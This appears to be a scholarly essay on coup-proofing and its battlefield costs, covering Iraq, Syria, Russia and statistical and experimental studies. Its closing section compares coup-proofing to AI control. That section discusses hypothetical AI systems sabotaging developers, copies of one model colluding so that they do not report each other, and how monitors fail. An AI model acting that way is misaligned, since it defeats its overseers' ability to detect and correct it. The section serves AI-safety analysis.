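Talmadge's thesis describes how Iraq's coup-proofing affected its forces in battle. Saddam Hussein distrusted many air force officers and discouraged them from cooperating with the army, because the two services together might have staged a coup. Reports from the front had to pass through several political circles before reaching the air force. In 1984 Iranian troops built a 17-kilometre pontoon bridge through the marshes without interference from Iraqi aircraft.

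In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's only outlet to the Gulf. Iraqi commanders there seem to have hidden their first losses because they feared punishment, which may help explain why headquarters kept expecting the main attack elsewhere. Party militiamen fled and left behind equipment that the Iranians used against other Iraqi units. The regular army and the Republican Guard then counterattacked for weeks but failed.

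That May, Saddam sent four divisions to seize Mehran, a nearly abandoned area across the border. Their commander asked to take the surrounding heights, but Saddam refused, apparently because this would have required elite troops he wanted in Baghdad. The Iranians took the heights instead and attacked from them. The commander's request for air support had to go through Baghdad, and approval came after his men had retreated. Saddam recalled him and is believed to have had him executed.

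After these defeats the generals demanded more freedom, and from 1986 Saddam gave it to the Republican Guard as he enlarged it. Ability mattered more in the choice of its officers, and its units practised large operations in realistic conditions. Its commanders could make more decisions in the field and share information with one another. Most of the army remained under the old controls, although a few divisions also received extra training. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) attributes the changes to Saddam's changing view of the threats he faced.

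The Guard improved gradually. When Iran attacked Basra in January 1987, Guard units held their positions after some army units had broken, but Iraqi tanks and infantry still counterattacked separately. Iraq coordinated its forces much better in April 1988, when it retook Faw.

| | Faw, 1986 | Faw, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi troops | About 25,000–32,000 once the front had settled | About 100,000 |
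| Iranian troops | About 20,000–25,000 once the front had settled | Between 5,000 and 15,000 |
| Air support | Up to 200 sorties a day, poorly coordinated with ground troops | More than 300 sorties, better coordinated |
| Chemical weapons | Used | Used |
| Result for Iraq | Counterattacks failed | Retook the peninsula in 35 hours |
| Iraqi losses | 8,000–10,000 killed or wounded | About 1,000 |

This change within one army is the strongest evidence for Talmadge's argument. Iraq had the same ruler, party and culture in 1988 as in 1986, whereas any two countries differ in many ways that could affect how they fight. Two of the army divisions that had received extra training also did well at Faw, where one broke through the Iranian lines and the other linked up with the Guard.

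Iran changed in the opposite direction. In the early battles, American-trained units from the Shah's old army fought more skilfully than the revolutionary volunteers, but Iran's leaders gave the volunteers the credit and pushed the regular officers aside. In August 1986 they dismissed the regular officer who had planned the capture of Faw. Talmadge acknowledges that the volunteers' cohesion is a problem for her theory, because they kept attacking for years under practices that should have made their units fall apart.

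### Other reasons for Iraq's recovery

More weapons alone cannot explain Iraq's success in 1988. Iraq had been better armed throughout the war but had failed to make its tanks, infantry and aircraft work together. During one week at Faw in 1986, it fired so heavily that it wore out 200 tank gun barrels, but this only halted the Iranians.

Chemical weapons are a more plausible explanation. Iraq used them in both battles, but rain and wind dispersed much of the gas in 1986. In 1988 Iraq surprised the defenders with a nerve agent that cleared quickly, so its troops could advance. The gas may have been more useful the second time, partly because Iraq coordinated it better with the advance.

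Iran was also exhausted. Its forces had shrunk to about 600,000 men, while Iraq had a million. The troops at Faw were mostly older soldiers and volunteers, and they had left many of their defences unfinished. Several units that might once have fought to the death gave up quickly.

Iraq also had much better odds at Faw in 1988, when it outnumbered the Iranians by at least six to one, than in 1986, when the two sides were nearly equal once the front settled. Talmadge plays down Iran's capture of Faw because Iran had surprise, superior numbers and a weak opponent. Iraq had all three in 1988, so its victory should be discounted somewhat too. Talmadge replies that Iraq had sometimes outnumbered the Iranians earlier in the war and still could not carry out a complex operation.

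Iraq may also have learned from experience. IDA, an American defence research institute, observes that the war's length and casualties forced both sides to adapt. Looser controls probably made it easier for Iraqi officers to act on what they had learned, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Saddam also transferred capable officers and soldiers from the army to the Guard, which may explain part of the Guard's improvement and may have weakened the army. Such transfers would have improved the Guard even if he had changed nothing else. But the army divisions that improved with extra training suggest that transfers were not the whole explanation.

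Iraq's better coordination in 1988 is good evidence that loosening the controls helped. It is weaker evidence of how much initiative junior officers had, because Saddam and six senior officers had planned the attack carefully. The size and speed of the victory probably owed at least as much to favorable odds and Iran's exhaustion.

### Can a ruler have both?

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that some rulers have secured control of their armies without losing fighting power. On this argument, measures do little military harm if they win officers' loyalty without changing how their units train, communicate and fight. Generous pay, gifts and political indoctrination fit this description. Restricting exercises or dismissing the best commanders would do more harm, because these measures directly affect what an army can do.

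Nazi Germany is an example of coup-proofing that did less damage to the army's fighting ability. From 1934 every soldier swore a personal oath to Hitler, who later made large secret payments to his most senior officers. He also had a parallel force, the Waffen-SS, but its divisions generally fought under army command at the front, which reduced coordination problems. Talmadge also cites Hitler's army as one that fought well under intense political control. Despite these measures, German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944.

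Indoctrination may even strengthen an army. Jasen Castillo's book *Endurance and War*, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 9* (Downes, Green and colleagues, 2017), seeks to explain why some armies keep fighting when they are losing. Castillo argues that soldiers hold out longer if the regime has an ideology that demands unconditional loyalty and can force people to conform, and that they fight more flexibly if the regime lets the army train without interference. Stalin's regime had such an ideology and could enforce conformity, but it interfered with training, so the Red Army endured terrible losses but was slow to adapt.

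Reiter and Talmadge agree that a ruler can control an army closely without ruining it. They differ more on how often he has that choice. An established ruling party can indoctrinate officers and watch them over many years. A ruler who has just seized power may have no such party, and his officers may take his money and overthrow him anyway. Talmadge expects the most damaging precautions in personal and military dictatorships, where institutions are weak. The measures that do less harm to the army may therefore be least reliable for the rulers most at risk of a coup.

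### Iraq in 2014

The Iraqi army that collapsed in Mosul in June 2014 was one the United States had helped build after dissolving Saddam's. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had brought back several of Saddam's controls. His office gave orders directly to commanders, bypassing the defence ministry, and he appointed senior officers temporarily so that parliament could not vote on them. Training also declined after American troops left at the end of 2011.

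The four practices and Quinlivan's point about parallel units fit this case well. The special operations forces under Maliki's direct control had extensive American training and fought much better than the army. They later led much of the fighting to retake Mosul.

Corruption was also a major cause. Later in 2014 Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, announced that investigators had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers", men who were on the payroll but did not serve. Their officers often kept some or all of the money. The garrison in Mosul was therefore much smaller than its official strength, and better coordination could not have replaced the missing men.

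Coup-proofing and corruption can reinforce each other. A prime minister who chooses commanders for their loyalty may tolerate their theft as a reward and because he trusts few possible replacements. But some officers would probably have stolen under any government, since oil money was plentiful and inspections were weak.

Many soldiers who were present also had little wish to fight. Much of Mosul's Sunni population distrusted the Shiite-led government and its army, and senior commanders left the city before their men did. Austin Long, writing in Downes and colleagues' roundtable, thinks Castillo's theory helps explain why the army disintegrated. Coup-proofing was probably one of the main causes in Mosul, but it contributed as much by damaging soldiers' trust in their commanders as by limiting their skill.

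### Russia in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 only partly fits the four practices. Its forces advanced along several widely separated routes, apparently without a single commander in the field until General Alexander Dvornikov took charge that April. Many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war. National Guard units equipped for riot control travelled with some of the first columns, which suggests that planners expected the fighting to end quickly.

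The divided command and the secrecy have a simpler possible explanation than fear of a coup. The Kremlin planned something closer to a police operation than a long war, partly because its prewar intelligence was poor. Secrecy also helps an attacker achieve surprise. Many Russian battalions were also short of infantry because the government relied on contract soldiers and did not order a mobilisation until September.

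Russia's military training is the clearest mismatch with Talmadge's framework. Russia regularly held very large exercises, including one in September 2021 that it claimed involved 200,000 people. The real number was probably lower, and some exercises were scripted for show, but a ruler terrified of his army would be unlikely to gather so many troops and tanks in one place.

Russia's treatment of its generals fits the pattern of coup-proofing better. Sergei Surovikin commanded the invasion force in Ukraine from October 2022 to January 2023 and oversaw the building of defensive lines that helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive the following summer. He had close ties to the Wagner mercenary group and lost his remaining command after it mutinied. His removal looks like a choice of loyalty over ability, although any government might dismiss a general it suspected of helping mutineers.

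In July 2023 General Ivan Popov, who commanded an army in southern Ukraine, said his superiors had dismissed him for complaining about heavy losses and a lack of artillery support. In April 2025 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for fraud. The case may be a warning to officers not to report bad news, if the charge was a pretext, or an example of corruption in the army, if he was guilty. It could be both, since an official who tolerates corruption can easily punish a critic for it.

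Russian forces later improved in several respects, including field defences and drone use, even though Putin did not give the army political independence. Much of the early failure must therefore have had causes that commanders could correct under the same ruler. Poor planning and too few infantry probably explain more of the failures in the first months than coup-proofing does, though coup-proofing may explain more about which generals kept their jobs.

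### Syria in December 2024

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive towards Aleppo on 27 November 2024 and took most of the city within days. They entered Damascus on 8 December, and Bashar al-Asad fled to Russia. Much of his army had retreated or gone home without a serious fight.

Under Bashar al-Assad, his father's system of rival forces and agencies still existed in a changed form, and his brother Maher commanded the 4th Armoured Division. Russia and Iran had also supported their own favoured units and militias during the civil war that began in 2011. The Syrian government therefore had many armed organisations but little ability to direct them all in a crisis.

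These divisions cannot explain the timing of the collapse, because they had existed for years. The army had lost much of the country in the first half of the civil war, but it had then recovered territory with help from Russian aircraft, Iranian advisers and fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement. By late 2024, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and a war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Russia, Iran and Hezbollah could not send enough help in time.

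Years of inflation had also reduced many soldiers' pay to the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month, and officers demanded bribes for leave. Asad ordered a 50 percent raise for career soldiers on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen. A soldier who earned 30 dollars a month would have received 45, which gave him little reason to risk his life for a government that seemed about to lose.

The better-equipped guards near Damascus mostly gave up too, though they might have fought hard on their own if poor coordination had been the main problem. This points to a loss of will throughout the armed forces, which low pay, corruption and absent allies explain better than rivalry between units.

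Coup-proofing probably helps explain why Asad depended so heavily on foreign forces. He could not fully trust his army, and when Syrians rose against him in 2011 he relied on a few loyal units to do most of the fighting. Foreign allies made up for that weakness for almost a decade, so the army's collapse in 2024 reflected both the long-standing weakness and the loss of their help.

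## Battlefield costs measured by statistics and experiment

The collapses of the Iraqi and Syrian armies had several causes, so they cannot show how much damage coup-proofing does by itself. Political scientists have therefore compared many wars to see whether coup-proofed armies do worse on average. A laboratory experiment has also tested how leaders choose commanders when a coup is possible.

### Comparing losses

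Victory is a crude measure of how well an army fights. The Soviet Union won the Winter War against Finland in 1939–40 but suffered more than five casualties for each one it inflicted. The United States won the 1991 Gulf War and inflicted more than thirty casualties for each one it suffered. Many observers took the Soviet losses as confirmation that Stalin's purges had crippled the Red Army, and Germany's leaders concluded that they could defeat it.

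The loss-exchange ratio, enemy casualties divided by one's own, measures this difference. An army that inflicts 2,000 casualties and suffers 1,000 has a ratio of 2, and its opponent has a ratio of 0.5. The Red Army's ratio against Finland was less than 0.2. (Some researchers divide the other way round, so a lower ratio is better in their work.)

An army's casualty ratio depends on its opponent's skill as well as its own. Suppose an ordinary army inflicts 1,000 casualties in a battle, while a coup-proofed army of the same size inflicts 600.

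| Army | Opponent | Casualties inflicted | Casualties suffered | Loss-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary | Coup-proofed | 1,000 | 600 | 1.67 |
| Coup-proofed | Ordinary | 600 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Coup-proofed | Coup-proofed | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |

The coup-proofed army scores 0.6 or 1 depending on its opponent, although its own skill is the same in both battles. A researcher who ignored the opponent would therefore underestimate the damage from coup-proofing whenever two coup-proofed states fought each other. The better predictor is how much more a state has coup-proofed than its enemy.

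Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing harms soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate different units. Their data on battles from this period supported the prediction that a state does worse the more it has coup-proofed relative to its opponent.

If this is right, coup-proofing puts a ruler at little disadvantage in a war against a neighbour who does the same, but at a large one against an enemy who trusts his officers. That would help explain why Iraq's army could fight Iran's to a stalemate for years but was no match for the American-led coalition in 1991.

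Their measure of coup-proofing, the effective number of ground forces, fits their explanation only loosely. It shows how a ruler divides his troops but not how he promotes or trains them. A ruler who keeps a single army, dismisses its best officers and forbids large exercises gets the lowest possible score. The study may therefore miss much of the damage from coup-proofing. It may also attribute harm from purges to divided forces, if rulers who divide their forces usually purge them too.

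### Which precautions go with defeat

Other researchers had used recent coups as a sign of poor relations between a government and its army. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, point out that this measure treats the United States and Iraq in 1991 as equivalent, because neither had recently had a coup. American officers accepted a strong norm against intervening in politics, whereas Saddam had purged anyone who might have been able to overthrow him.

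Narang and Talmadge built a new dataset to measure such differences. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, the dataset covers countries that fought wars against other states over the last century and records answers to thirteen questions about each. The questions include whether an intelligence service watched the regular army, whether the army had repressed dissent in the previous five years, and whether officers and civilian leaders had a regular forum for exchanging information. Narang and Talmadge then used regression to see which answers were associated with victory or defeat.

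One study found that coup-proofing regimes, and states whose armies had a significant internal role, were substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for regime type and material capabilities. According to Chicago Policy Review's account of the study, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as armies that did not, and armies that took a large part in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of the others.

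Paramilitary organisations, heavily armed police and ideological training had no significant effect on who won. This need not contradict Pilster and Böhmelt's result, because the two studies measure different things. A country may have a paramilitary force too small to change its effective number of forces. It may also win a war despite heavy losses caused by poor cooperation between its forces, as the Soviet Union did in Finland.

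Narang and Talmadge's pattern fits Talmadge's case studies, in which most of the damage came from how the ruler treated officers inside the regular army. It suggests that keeping a second force near the palace may weaken an army less in war than choosing its commanders for loyalty. But an effect that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially with so few wars to study.

A researcher who tests thirteen unrelated factors at the 5 percent level has about a 49 percent chance of finding at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹³). Chance is a less likely explanation here because several of the factors pointed in the same direction. Hindsight may be a more serious problem. Historians look for the causes of a defeat, so the books that researchers rely on are more likely to mention purges and favouritism in a losing army than in a winning one.

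Chicago Policy Review also quotes Narang and Talmadge as finding that every army that excluded officers on grounds such as ethnicity or ideology lost within six months. If the other armies lost a third as often, they lost about a third of their wars. A group is more likely to have a 100 percent loss rate if it is small. One explanation that fits the short wars is that these armies lost before their rulers had time to loosen the controls, as Saddam did in the sixth year of his war with Iran.

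### Too few wars

By one standard count, states fought only 46 wars against one another in the twentieth century, so even a large effect of coup-proofing is hard to establish. If, for example, 12 of 20 coup-proofed states lost their wars, compared with 8 of 20 other states, the difference would be 20 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −10 to 50 points, so the data would be compatible with coup-proofing having no effect.

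Studying individual battles gives researchers more observations but not many more regimes. Fifty battles between Iran and Iraq provide evidence about only two countries, and many of those battles shared the same weather, weapons and commanders.

The casualty figures are also unreliable. If two armies each lose 1,000 men, and each reports double the enemy's losses and half its own, both will claim a loss-exchange ratio of 4 when the true ratio was 1. Coup-proofed regimes may be especially likely to hide losses, because their officers fear punishment for bad news. The data would then overstate how well their armies fought.

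In a war with more than two participants, a country's total losses do not show which enemy inflicted them. A dataset based on US Army research gives losses for individual battles, but its 381 battles come from only 18 of the century's 46 wars, and 85 percent of the battles involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Pilster and Böhmelt covered more of the recent wars but took all their casualty figures from a single reference work. A newer database averages the figures from many histories but stops in 1990.

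### Wars that rulers avoid

A ruler who fears a coup may start a foreign quarrel to distract his officers or rally support, which political scientists call diversionary conflict. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterweights make such conflict less useful to the ruler, because he is already safer, and also leave him less able to fight. His data for 1962 to 2000 support the prediction that rulers at risk of a coup start more disputes, but less so as they build up counterweights.

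Powell cites Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko as an example. Mobutu at first tried to build a professional army and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. He changed course after the army's high command resisted his choice of prime minister, and created many rival security organisations. Communication between the services became so poor that the air force accidentally bombed its own soldiers shortly before rebels invaded Shaba province in 1977.

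A ruler who knows his army is weak will avoid some wars, so his win rate can understate the damage from coup-proofing. Suppose rulers start only wars they have at least an even chance of winning. An ordinary army has chances of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent in five possible wars, so its ruler fights all five and wins 70 percent of them on average. Coup-proofing lowers each chance by 20 points. The coup-proofed ruler then fights only the three easiest wars and wins 60 percent of them on average. The two win rates differ by 10 points, half the real effect, and they omit whatever the coup-proofed ruler gave up by avoiding the other two wars.

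If stronger states tend to attack coup-proofed ones, the bias runs the other way, because a country that a superpower invades will usually lose however it manages its officers. Adjusting for military strength may not solve this problem. Powell expects authoritarian rulers to spend much of any extra military budget on private rewards for officers, so an army that looks well funded may be weak for that reason alone.

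A ruler's other problems can also distort the comparison. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), a statistical model of coups, finds that coup-proofed regimes tend to be weaker and suggests that governments may coup-proof because they are vulnerable. A poor and divided country might both coup-proof and lose wars without one causing the other. War can also change coup-proofing. Talmadge and Piplani found that coup risk falls during long wars. If a ruler relaxes his controls as a result, a study that records those controls only at the start will misjudge the army that finishes the war.

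Differences between democracies and dictatorships also make the military cost of coup-proofing harder to measure. Pilster and Böhmelt (2012), in *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?*, start from earlier research showing that democracies are more successful in war. If democracies coup-proof less, researchers may credit democracy for the effects of trusting the officer corps, or blame coup-proofing for other weaknesses of dictatorships. The democratic advantage also depends on the outcome measured, since democracies in the newer battle database have no better loss-exchange ratios than other states.

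### Unequal armies

The political scientist Jason Lyall offers a different explanation for poor performance in *Divided Armies* (2020), a study of 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. He argues that armies fight badly when the state treats some soldiers' ethnic groups as second-class members of the nation.

He measures this with a military inequality coefficient. Each group's share of the army, p, is multiplied by a score, t, for how the state treated the group before the war: 0 for full membership, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for violent repression. The coefficient is the sum of these products:

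MI = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + p₃t₃ + …

If 60 percent of an army's soldiers come from a favoured group, 30 percent from a group that suffers discrimination and 10 percent from one that the state has attacked, the coefficient is 0 + 0.15 + 0.10, or 0.25.

Lyall finds that more unequal armies have worse loss-exchange ratios and more mass desertion and defection. Soldiers from mistreated groups have less reason to risk their lives for the state and may trust one another more than they trust their officers. Commanders who expect these soldiers to run restrict what they can do, perhaps by keeping them in simple formations or posting other troops behind them with orders to shoot deserters.

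This is a serious alternative to the coup-proofing explanation because one policy often produces both conditions. A ruler who gives the best commands to his own sect protects himself from a coup and also tells everyone else in the army that they rank lower. Narang and Talmadge's result about excluding officers for reasons other than merit could therefore support either explanation.

Inequality may be part of coup-proofing or a separate cause of poor battlefield performance, depending on which came first. If a ruler excludes a community from command because he fears a coup, the resulting desertions are an effect of coup-proofing, and a study that adjusts for inequality will underestimate that effect. But if the discrimination began long before he feared a coup, it may have made both his officers restless and his soldiers unreliable, and a study that doesn't adjust for inequality would wrongly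 attribute the desertions to coup-proofing.

Researchers can learn most from armies that had either coup-proofing or inequality among their soldiers, but not both. The United States segregated its Black soldiers in the Second World War without any fear of a coup. However, they made up only roughly a tenth of the army, so its inequality coefficient would be about 0.05, too low to expect much effect on the whole army. Iraq's military recovery after 1986 is more informative. Saddam loosened his controls over the Republican Guard without ending discrimination against Shiites and Kurds, and the Guard fought better, which inequality cannot easily explain. But the mass surrenders of Iraqi conscripts in 1991 are easier to explain if many of them felt no loyalty to the regime.

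### Distance from the capital

Most of these comparisons treat an army's skill as constant across a whole war or country. *Capital gains* (2026), an article in *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, examines how government troops' performance varies with distance from the capital and how counterbalancing changes this relationship.

Armies usually weaken as they move away from their base, because supplies and reinforcements have further to travel. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962. *Capital gains* argues that the effect of distance on performance depends on how much the ruler counterbalances. If so, the same divided forces could harm military performance a lot in one part of a country and little in another, which would revise the idea that counterbalancing is equally harmful everywhere.

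Coup-proofing could plausibly harm military performance either far from the capital or near it. Powell (2017) argued that a frightened ruler keeps his best units at home, which would leave distant troops to fight without them. But rulers restrict training most tightly near the capital, and rival forces are most likely to get in each other's way there. A commander in a remote province may have more freedom because he is too far away to seize the palace.

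An average can hide this difference. Suppose an army that is not counterbalanced has a loss-exchange ratio of 1.5 near the capital and 1.2 far from it, for an average of 1.35. A counterbalanced army might have ratios of 1.5 near the capital and 0.8 far away, or 1.2 and 1.1. Both average 1.15, so a study of national averages would find the same decline in each case. In the first case, though, the ruler could still defend his capital just as well and would be at a disadvantage only on a distant border. In the second, most of the decline would be near the capital, where a defeat could end his rule.

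### A coup game in the laboratory

In *Coup-proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, Bausch (2018) used a laboratory game to control which rulers had reason to fear a coup, which was not possible in any of the studies above. The game was inspired partly by Nuri al-Maliki's treatment of the Iraqi army.

Participants played in small groups, each with a leader who appointed one member as general. The group then fought a war in every round. All members benefited equally from a victory, and even a defeated group received something. The general earned a bonus for commanding, and the leader benefited from holding office.

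Bausch compared three versions of the game:

- In the coup version, the general could try to take the leader's place. If he failed, he lost his bonus.
- In the election version, the group voted on its leader. Theory predicted a two-to-two tie in each round, which a random draw would settle.
- In the remaining version, the leader could not lose office.

One part of the experiment tested the loyalty–competence trade-off. Each group contained subgroups, and a general from the leader's own subgroup had less reason to overthrow her. The other part tested rotation. A general gained experience by commanding, even in defeat, which made him more useful in the next war but also more dangerous to the leader.

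To illustrate the leader's problem with invented numbers rather than Bausch's, suppose she values victory at 10 and office at 8. An able general wins with probability 0.8 but will attempt a coup that has a 0.5 chance of success, while a loyal one wins with probability 0.6 and will not attempt a coup. The able general is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 to her and the loyal one 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so she appoints the loyal one, although this lowers the expected value of the war to everyone in the group from 8 to 6. If coups were impossible, the able general would be worth 16 and she would appoint him.

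Leaders in the experiment behaved broadly as this reasoning predicts. They were more likely to choose loyal generals or rotate their generals when coups were possible than when they faced elections or could not lose office. Because the versions of the experiment differed only in how a leader could lose office, either the danger of a coup or chance must have caused the difference. Reverse causality, ethnic inequality and national poverty cannot explain it.

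The rules in some ways made coup-proofing less attractive than it is in reality. War was certain in every round, so a bad general always hurt the leader, whereas real rulers may go decades without a war. A leader who fell to a coup also kept her earnings from the war, whereas real rulers may lose their lives. The game also shows that leaders will weaken their forces even when everybody agrees about the foreign threat. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, disagreement about the threat made coups possible.

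But other rules had the opposite effect. No leader could lose office by losing a war, which removed one of the main reasons a real ruler would want an able general. Bausch defends this choice by arguing that wars seldom threaten a state's existence and that defeat only moderately affects autocrats' chances of staying in office.

The participants did not always behave as the theory assumed. A coup's odds of success had only a small and statistically insignificant relationship to whether generals attempted one. In the coup version, leaders should always have chosen the general from their own subgroup when he was also the ablest, but they did so 92.4 percent of the time. The others may have stopped trusting a general who had already tried to overthrow them. Individual players could also affect the results, since one elected leader made 6 of the 21 poor choices Bausch recorded for that group.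 Two of the differences he reports are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, with p-values just under 0.06 and 0.13.

Bausch's experiment is evidence about whom leaders appoint but not about how armies fight, because Bausch set each general's chance of winning. A less able commander was therefore bound to lose more often. In a real army, a loyal general might make up for modest ability because the ruler lets him train his troops properly and act quickly. Participants in laboratory games, who are usually students, also play for small sums among people they may never meet again. Such games can show that the danger of a coup changes people's choices even without hatred or fear of death, but not how strongly a ruler would react after one of his own officers tried to kill him, or how soldiers would fight under a commander who owed his job to his family.

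### Making up for a weak army

Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that coup-proofing reduces the benefit a state gets from additional military spending. This makes other kinds of protection more attractive to its ruler, particularly alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A test using worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 supported both predictions. It measured coup-proofing partly by the effective number of ground forces and partly by whether an ethnic minority ruled the country. Counting only allies stronger than the state gave similar results, so the finding about alliances does not come merely from weak states signing treaties with one another.

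Iraq illustrates the argument. Saddam needed larger forces to fight Iran but feared they would endanger his regime, and his government turned to chemical weapons to help its conventional troops. Gas can kill enemy soldiers without the cooperation of many officers, although at Faw it worked better once Iraq's troops coordinated well.

The evidence on weapons is less certain than the evidence on alliances because governments hide weapons programmes. Peru appears on some lists of suspected chemical weapons states, but the specialists Brown and colleagues consulted could not confirm that it had a programme. So few countries have built nuclear weapons that a handful of cases can strongly affect the estimates. In one comparison, the model puts the chance of possessing nuclear weapons at 98.4 percent for a country ruled by an ethnic minority and 42.6 percent for other countries. Even the lower figure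 is far above the real share of countries with nuclear weapons, so it cannot describe a typical state.

White-ruled South Africa does not fit easily with the idea that governments build nuclear weapons to make up for a weak army. It built them even though its army was highly effective by regional standards. Brown and colleagues reply that the army would have been better if the government had recruited from the whole population. That may be true, but it would be true of almost any army that excludes people, and it does not show that South Africa built the bomb because its army was weak.

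Alliances may lead rulers to divide their forces, rather than the reverse. The political scientist Hillel Frisch argued that regimes with a powerful patron, especially the United States, can risk dividing their forces because the patron will protect them. Saudi Arabia could fit either account. A researcher would need to find out whether rulers usually divided their forces before or after they gained the ally.

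Allies and unconventional weapons can also hide the cost of coup-proofing from studies of war. If a foreign air force stops an offensive that the ruler's own army could not have stopped, he may win the war, and his army will then appear successful in the data.

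## What the comparison suggests for controlling AI systems

AI developers face a problem like the guardianship dilemma. An AI system good enough to write a company's software may also be good enough to sabotage it, and developers cannot be sure that the system will do what they intend. Researchers in AI control look for safety measures that would hold even if the system were working against its overseers.

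Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes coup prevention among the subjects he consults for ideas in his post *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* (13 August 2024). He recommends Singh's *Seizing Power*, which he thinks is much better than Luttwak's handbook, and mentions research on the trade-off between coup-proofing and military effectiveness.

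His reading about power affected his views on when one group can control another in a very unequal relationship, but it gave him few specific lessons for AI control, "because the settings are very different".

### Employees as a closer comparison

Shlegeris thinks AI control most closely resembles protection against insider threats, meaning employees who misuse the access they need for their jobs. A bank teller can take money from customers' accounts, and a programmer can damage the company's code. An AI system working inside a company is in a similar position, because it starts with only the access the developer gives it. It also has a lot to lose if the developer catches it, whereas an anonymous outside attacker can often try again.

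A coup plotter also fears discovery, but he commands armed men. Once they are moving, the ruler cannot stop them by revoking his access, as an employer could with an employee. An AI system resembles the employee as long as its developer can cut it off. The comparison with coups would fit better if the system could do decisive damage before anyone stopped it, or if the developer depended on it too much to switch it off.

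### How the two problems correspond

Shlegeris does not match each coup-proofing tool with an AI control tool. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, adds the suggestion that AI systems from different developers could monitor each other where the stakes are high. The table separates what these two works propose from what is only inferred from them.

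| Coup-proofing | Possible counterpart in AI control | Where the parallel comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counterweights and overlapping security agencies | Separate AI systems that monitor one another | Forethought proposes the monitoring; the match with counterweights is an inference |
| Promotion by loyalty | Relying on weaker AI models that developers have more reason to trust | Shlegeris lists trusted models as an advantage; the match with promotion is an inference |
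| Limits on fuel, ammunition and exercises | Limits on what an AI system can reach | Shlegeris describes the limits; the match with armies is an inference |
| Less fighting power | Less useful AI systems | Shlegeris mentions both trade-offs |

Coup-proofing depends on what guards and informers want, what they stand to lose, and whether they are likely to turn on the ruler together, so a similar arrangement for controlling AI systems may not work.

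### Why a monitor would report a plot

Saddam Hussein's security agencies had reason to expose one another because each wanted money and influence at the others' expense. An AI monitor has no career to advance, and its developer may not know whether it has any interests. Shlegeris notes that developers know less about their AI systems' possible motives than employers usually know about their staff's. It would therefore be risky to assume that two AI systems will compete just because their developer gave them competing jobs.

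A monitor may not need a motive to report misconduct, however. People trust a smoke alarm, even though it gains nothing by going off, because it is too simple to do anything else. Developers might trust a weak AI model for a similar reason, if it can recognise suspicious behaviour but could not carry out an elaborate deception. Even a mediocre officer can keep a secret, so rulers have no good equivalent.

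Guards often resist coups, as De Bruin found, partly because the new rulers might disband them. An AI monitor may have no similar reason to resist a plot against its overseers. Even if it cared about its own future, it would not necessarily be safer under its present overseers, because developers regularly replace old models with new ones.

A ruler's guard is hard to buy off because the guard can't be sure the plotters will keep their promises after a coup. This commitment problem protects the ruler only if the guard and the plotters want different things. Two copies of an AI model that shared a goal would not need to promise each other anything, because if either copy achieved the goal, both would get what they wanted.

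### Copies that are disloyal together

In Shlegeris's view, the most important difference between AI systems and employees is that most of a company's AI systems could be disloyal at once. It is very unlikely that 90 percent of the people at a large technology company are spies, but a company may run many copies of one AI model, and if that model is disloyal, all of them may be. Asking a randomly chosen colleague to check a programmer's work is a good precaution in a company with few spies, but it is useless if both are copies of the same disloyal model.

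Suppose that 1 percent of a company's employees are spies, independently of one another. The chance that a programmer and a randomly chosen reviewer are both spies is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the programmer and reviewer are instead both copies of one AI model that has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are disloyal is 1 in 100. Adding a third or fourth copy would not reduce the chance that all of them are disloyal, just as extra informers from one clan add little if the whole clan keeps silent.

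People's loyalties are correlated to varying degrees. The Asads' Alawite officers still had different commanders, ambitions and grudges, and in 1984 some of them opposed Rifaat. Copies of an AI model start out identical. Different instructions or information may make them behave differently, but a developer cannot count on that to make one copy report another.

A developer could use a different model as the monitor, though it would have to choose between ability and trust. Suppose again that the main system has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, and that a disloyal system will attempt sabotage. A weak but fully trustworthy monitor misses 60 percent of attempts. A strong monitor misses only 10 percent if it is loyal, but has a probability c of being disloyal whenever the main system is, and then reports nothing. The chance of undetected sabotage is:

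- 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6 percent with the weak monitor
- 0.01 × [c + 0.1 × (1 − c)] with the strong monitor

If c is 0.3, the strong monitor is better, with a 0.37 percent chance of undetected sabotage. If c is 0.7, the chance with the strong monitor rises to 0.73 percent, and the weak monitor is better. The two monitors are equally good when c is about 0.56.

The best choice therefore depends on how likely different models are to be disloyal together, which is hard to know in advance. Models from rival companies may have less in common than copies of one model, but they could develop the same faults if the companies train them on similar material with similar methods. Forethought adds that rival systems can check one another only if they are about equally capable, so the arrangement fails if one developer gets far ahead.

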